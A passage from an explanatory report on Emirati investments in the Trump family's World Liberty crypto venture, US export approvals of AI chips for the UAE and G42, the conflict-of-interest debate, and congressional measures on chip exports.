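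Some of the money went to the founders' families. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee that relies mainly on news stories, says the first payments were at least $187 million to Trump family entities and $31 million to the Witkoffs. It also says that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

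Sheikh Tahnoon also negotiates with Washington. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes him as a key intermediary who went to the White House in 2025 to tell Trump about the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment plan. He was therefore one of his government's negotiators as well as chairman of the company that wanted the chips and a business partner of the president's family.

In May 2025 World Liberty announced the second large transaction, in which MGX would use World Liberty's new stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, here one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar for each token, usually invests it in a safe asset such as short-term government debt, and keeps the interest.

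MGX could have paid in dollars, but it paid in USD1, which gave World Liberty $2 billion of reserves that could earn interest for as long as Binance kept the tokens. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family. Binance still held more than $2 billion of the tokens that July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
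| 16 January 2025 | Tahnoon-linked company agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will pay Binance $2 billion in USD1 |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 15 May 2025 | The United States and the UAE announce their AI partnership |
| 19 November 2025 | Commerce approves up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42, and the same for Humain |
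| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the 49% stake |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS exempts G42 from licensing for a time and promises MGX favourable review |

In one sentence of the July rule in the Federal Register, BIS promises to look favourably on MGX's licence applications. The rule doesn't mention MGX anywhere else. BIS gave reasons for treating the UAE better, but none for singling out MGX.

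### The denials

A World Liberty spokesperson told Fortune that any claim of a link between the deal and the administration's actions on chips was "100% false". The spokesperson also called it ridiculous to hold a private American company to a special standard when it raises capital. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were "no conflicts of interest". Trump said he had not known about the $500 million because his sons and family were handling the business.

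If Trump did not know about the investment in 2025, as reported, it could not have influenced him that year. But he knew by February 2026, when reporters asked him about it, five months before the July rule. The trust keeps him out of daily management but still lets him profit. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said his financial disclosure showed a gain of $263 million related to the deal, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

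### Timing and proof

The order of events is suspicious. A foreign official's company paid a large sum to an incoming president's family, neither side announced it, and companies chaired by the same official later received valuable permissions. Officials and investors had an obvious reason to expect the money would be welcome.

The order of events alone cannot show that the payments caused the decisions. A better test is whether the UAE got something that similar countries that made no such payment did not. On the large decisions of 2025, it mostly did not. Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule helped dozens of countries, and Nvidia had campaigned against the rule. Commerce gave Humain the same ceiling as G42 on the same day, although there is no report of Humain buying into World Liberty. G42 also waited six months for its approval, and in July 2025 American officials discussed cutting off its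 direct supply.

The July 2026 rule fits the suspicion better. BIS gave Saudi Arabia no comparable relief, and it made a promise to MGX by name without stating a reason. The UAE had fought alongside the United States against Iran, which is a plausible reason for BIS to treat it better than its neighbours. But this explains the relief for the country more easily than the promise to one investment fund. CNBC, in a report republished by ChinaTechNews, found no evidence in the rule's text that the World Liberty dealings had influenced Commerce.

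Senate Banking Democrats list ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the investment. Besides the chip decisions, they include a $1.4 billion arms sale, faster review of foreign investments, the end of a government lawsuit against Binance, and MGX's 15% stake in TikTok's American business. The list contains only favourable decisions, so it cannot show how often decisions went against the UAE. Some of the actions also fit wider policies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, dropped cases against several crypto companies in 2025, including some with no known Emirati connection.

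To prove bribery, prosecutors would have to show that someone gave something of value in return for an official act. In the chip deals, that would probably take messages, testimony or drafts showing that an official linked the two, and nobody has published such evidence.

An official has a conflict of interest when private interests could affect a public decision, even if they don't and no favors are traded. The White House denies that Trump has a conflict, but his situation meets this definition because his family earned money from a foreign official whose companies needed the administration's approval. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest exempts the president. The Constitution forbids officials to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent, but courts have never settled how far this applies to a president's businesses. Lawsuits over Trump's hotels ended after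 his first term without a ruling on the question.

### What Congress can do

Congress does not vote on ordinary chip licences. It can change the law, restrict how Commerce spends its budget, or question officials. The majority party normally controls committee subpoenas, so the minority must rely on letters, reports and whatever witnesses agree to answer.

The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a more specific tool against regulations such as the July 2026 rule. Congress can pass a resolution of disapproval within 60 days, according to GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*. A successful resolution cancels the rule and stops the agency from issuing a substantially similar one unless a new law allows it. The Senate can pass the resolution by simple majority, but a president is unlikely to sign one against his own administration's rule, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each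 chamber.

Warren has used this law against BIS before. In March 2026, she and ten other Democratic senators introduced *S.J. Res. 112* (2026), which would overturn the suspension of a rule extending trade restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The resolution reached the Senate calendar. The same procedure would apply to the UAE's new status.

By contrast, the president must notify Congress of large arms sales, and members can force a vote on blocking them. That is why the first congressional fight over Emirati influence was about helicopters and bombs.

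### What Congress has tried

On the day the chip partnership was announced in Abu Dhabi, Meeks and Jacobs introduced joint resolutions against more than $1 billion of arms sales to the UAE (*House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks, Jacobs Introduce Joint Resolutions*, 2025). Senator Chris Murphy forced votes on similar resolutions against the UAE and Qatar on 11 June 2025, asking the Senate to stand against "the corruption of American foreign policy" (Congressional Record, 2025). Both resolutions failed by 39 votes to 56, with four Democrats opposed (Axios, *GOP protects billions in weapons sales from Democratic retaliation*, 2025).

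Senator Coons, one of those Democrats, agreed with Murphy about the corruption but not the remedy. In *Senator Coons Statement on Joint Resolution of Disapproval Vote* (2025), he objected that the resolutions would target other countries instead of holding Trump accountable. Republicans, who held the majority, mostly voted to let the sales go ahead.

At a hearing in February 2026, Democrats asked Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, about the World Liberty stake. He defended the government's checks on the UAE, saying it had taken "verifiable steps" to deal with concerns about China, according to an article republished by MEXC. That defense did not address the question about the president's family.

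After the July 2026 rule, Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, to testify. She and other Senate Democrats also asked for hearings into whether Emirati investments had influenced policy on chips and arms. Representative Kamlager-Dove's office sent a letter questioning the criteria behind the UAE's new status and asking whether political influence had played a part. These efforts have produced no public finding about how BIS reached its decision.

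Bills on chip exports have won support from both parties, mainly because they target China.

| Measure | Main provision | Effect on Gulf buyers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain AI Act | American customers get first refusal on scarce chips | Uncertain | Negotiators removed it from the 2025 defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars the best chips from China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | Limits Chinese customers' use of overseas data centres | Leaders cleared it for the 2026 defence bill |
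| Chip Security Act | Requires tracking of exported chips | Covers chips sent to the Gulf | Leaders cleared it for the 2026 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce license remote use of controlled chips | Could cover Gulf data centres | Passed the House |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards people who report smuggling | Covers smuggling through the Gulf | Passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House |

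The Gain AI Act could have mattered most to the Gulf. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, a chipmaker applying for an export licence would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that the foreign buyer would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyer's home market. G42 would have struggled to meet the last condition, since the Abu Dhabi campus is meant to serve customers across a wide region. But Eastland describes the bill as aimed at sales to China, so its effect on Gulf licences would have depended on the final wording. Nvidia lobbied against the bill with White House backing, and negotiators dropped it.

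The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a power over chip exports similar to the one it has over arms sales. According to Kasanmascheff, the bill as introduced in the House required the Commerce Department to notify committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could use that time to block them by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. But the review covers exports to China and similar countries, so a sale to G42 or Humain would not trigger it.

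The Chip Security Act would reach the Gulf because its tracking requirement applies to advanced chips sent abroad in general. It passed the same committee in March 2026, and would also require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Under the whistleblower bill, people whose information leads to a penalty could receive 10% to 30% of the fine, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That might tempt an employee of a Dubai trading company to speak up.

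*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the administration had not endorsed the bills in the defence package by November, although the White House had added language to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese use of overseas data centres. The package still needed final votes and Trump's signature in early December. It is likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

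None of these bills would limit how many chips the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar can buy for their own use, or require those governments to respect human rights. They also would not stop a president's family from doing business with a foreign official who needs American licences. The bills have broad support because members of Congress agree about China, but they agree much less about the Gulf.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority, to change the law. But their committee chairs will be able to subpoena World Liberty's contracts, Commerce's drafts of the July rule, and any messages about who asked for the sentence on MGX.
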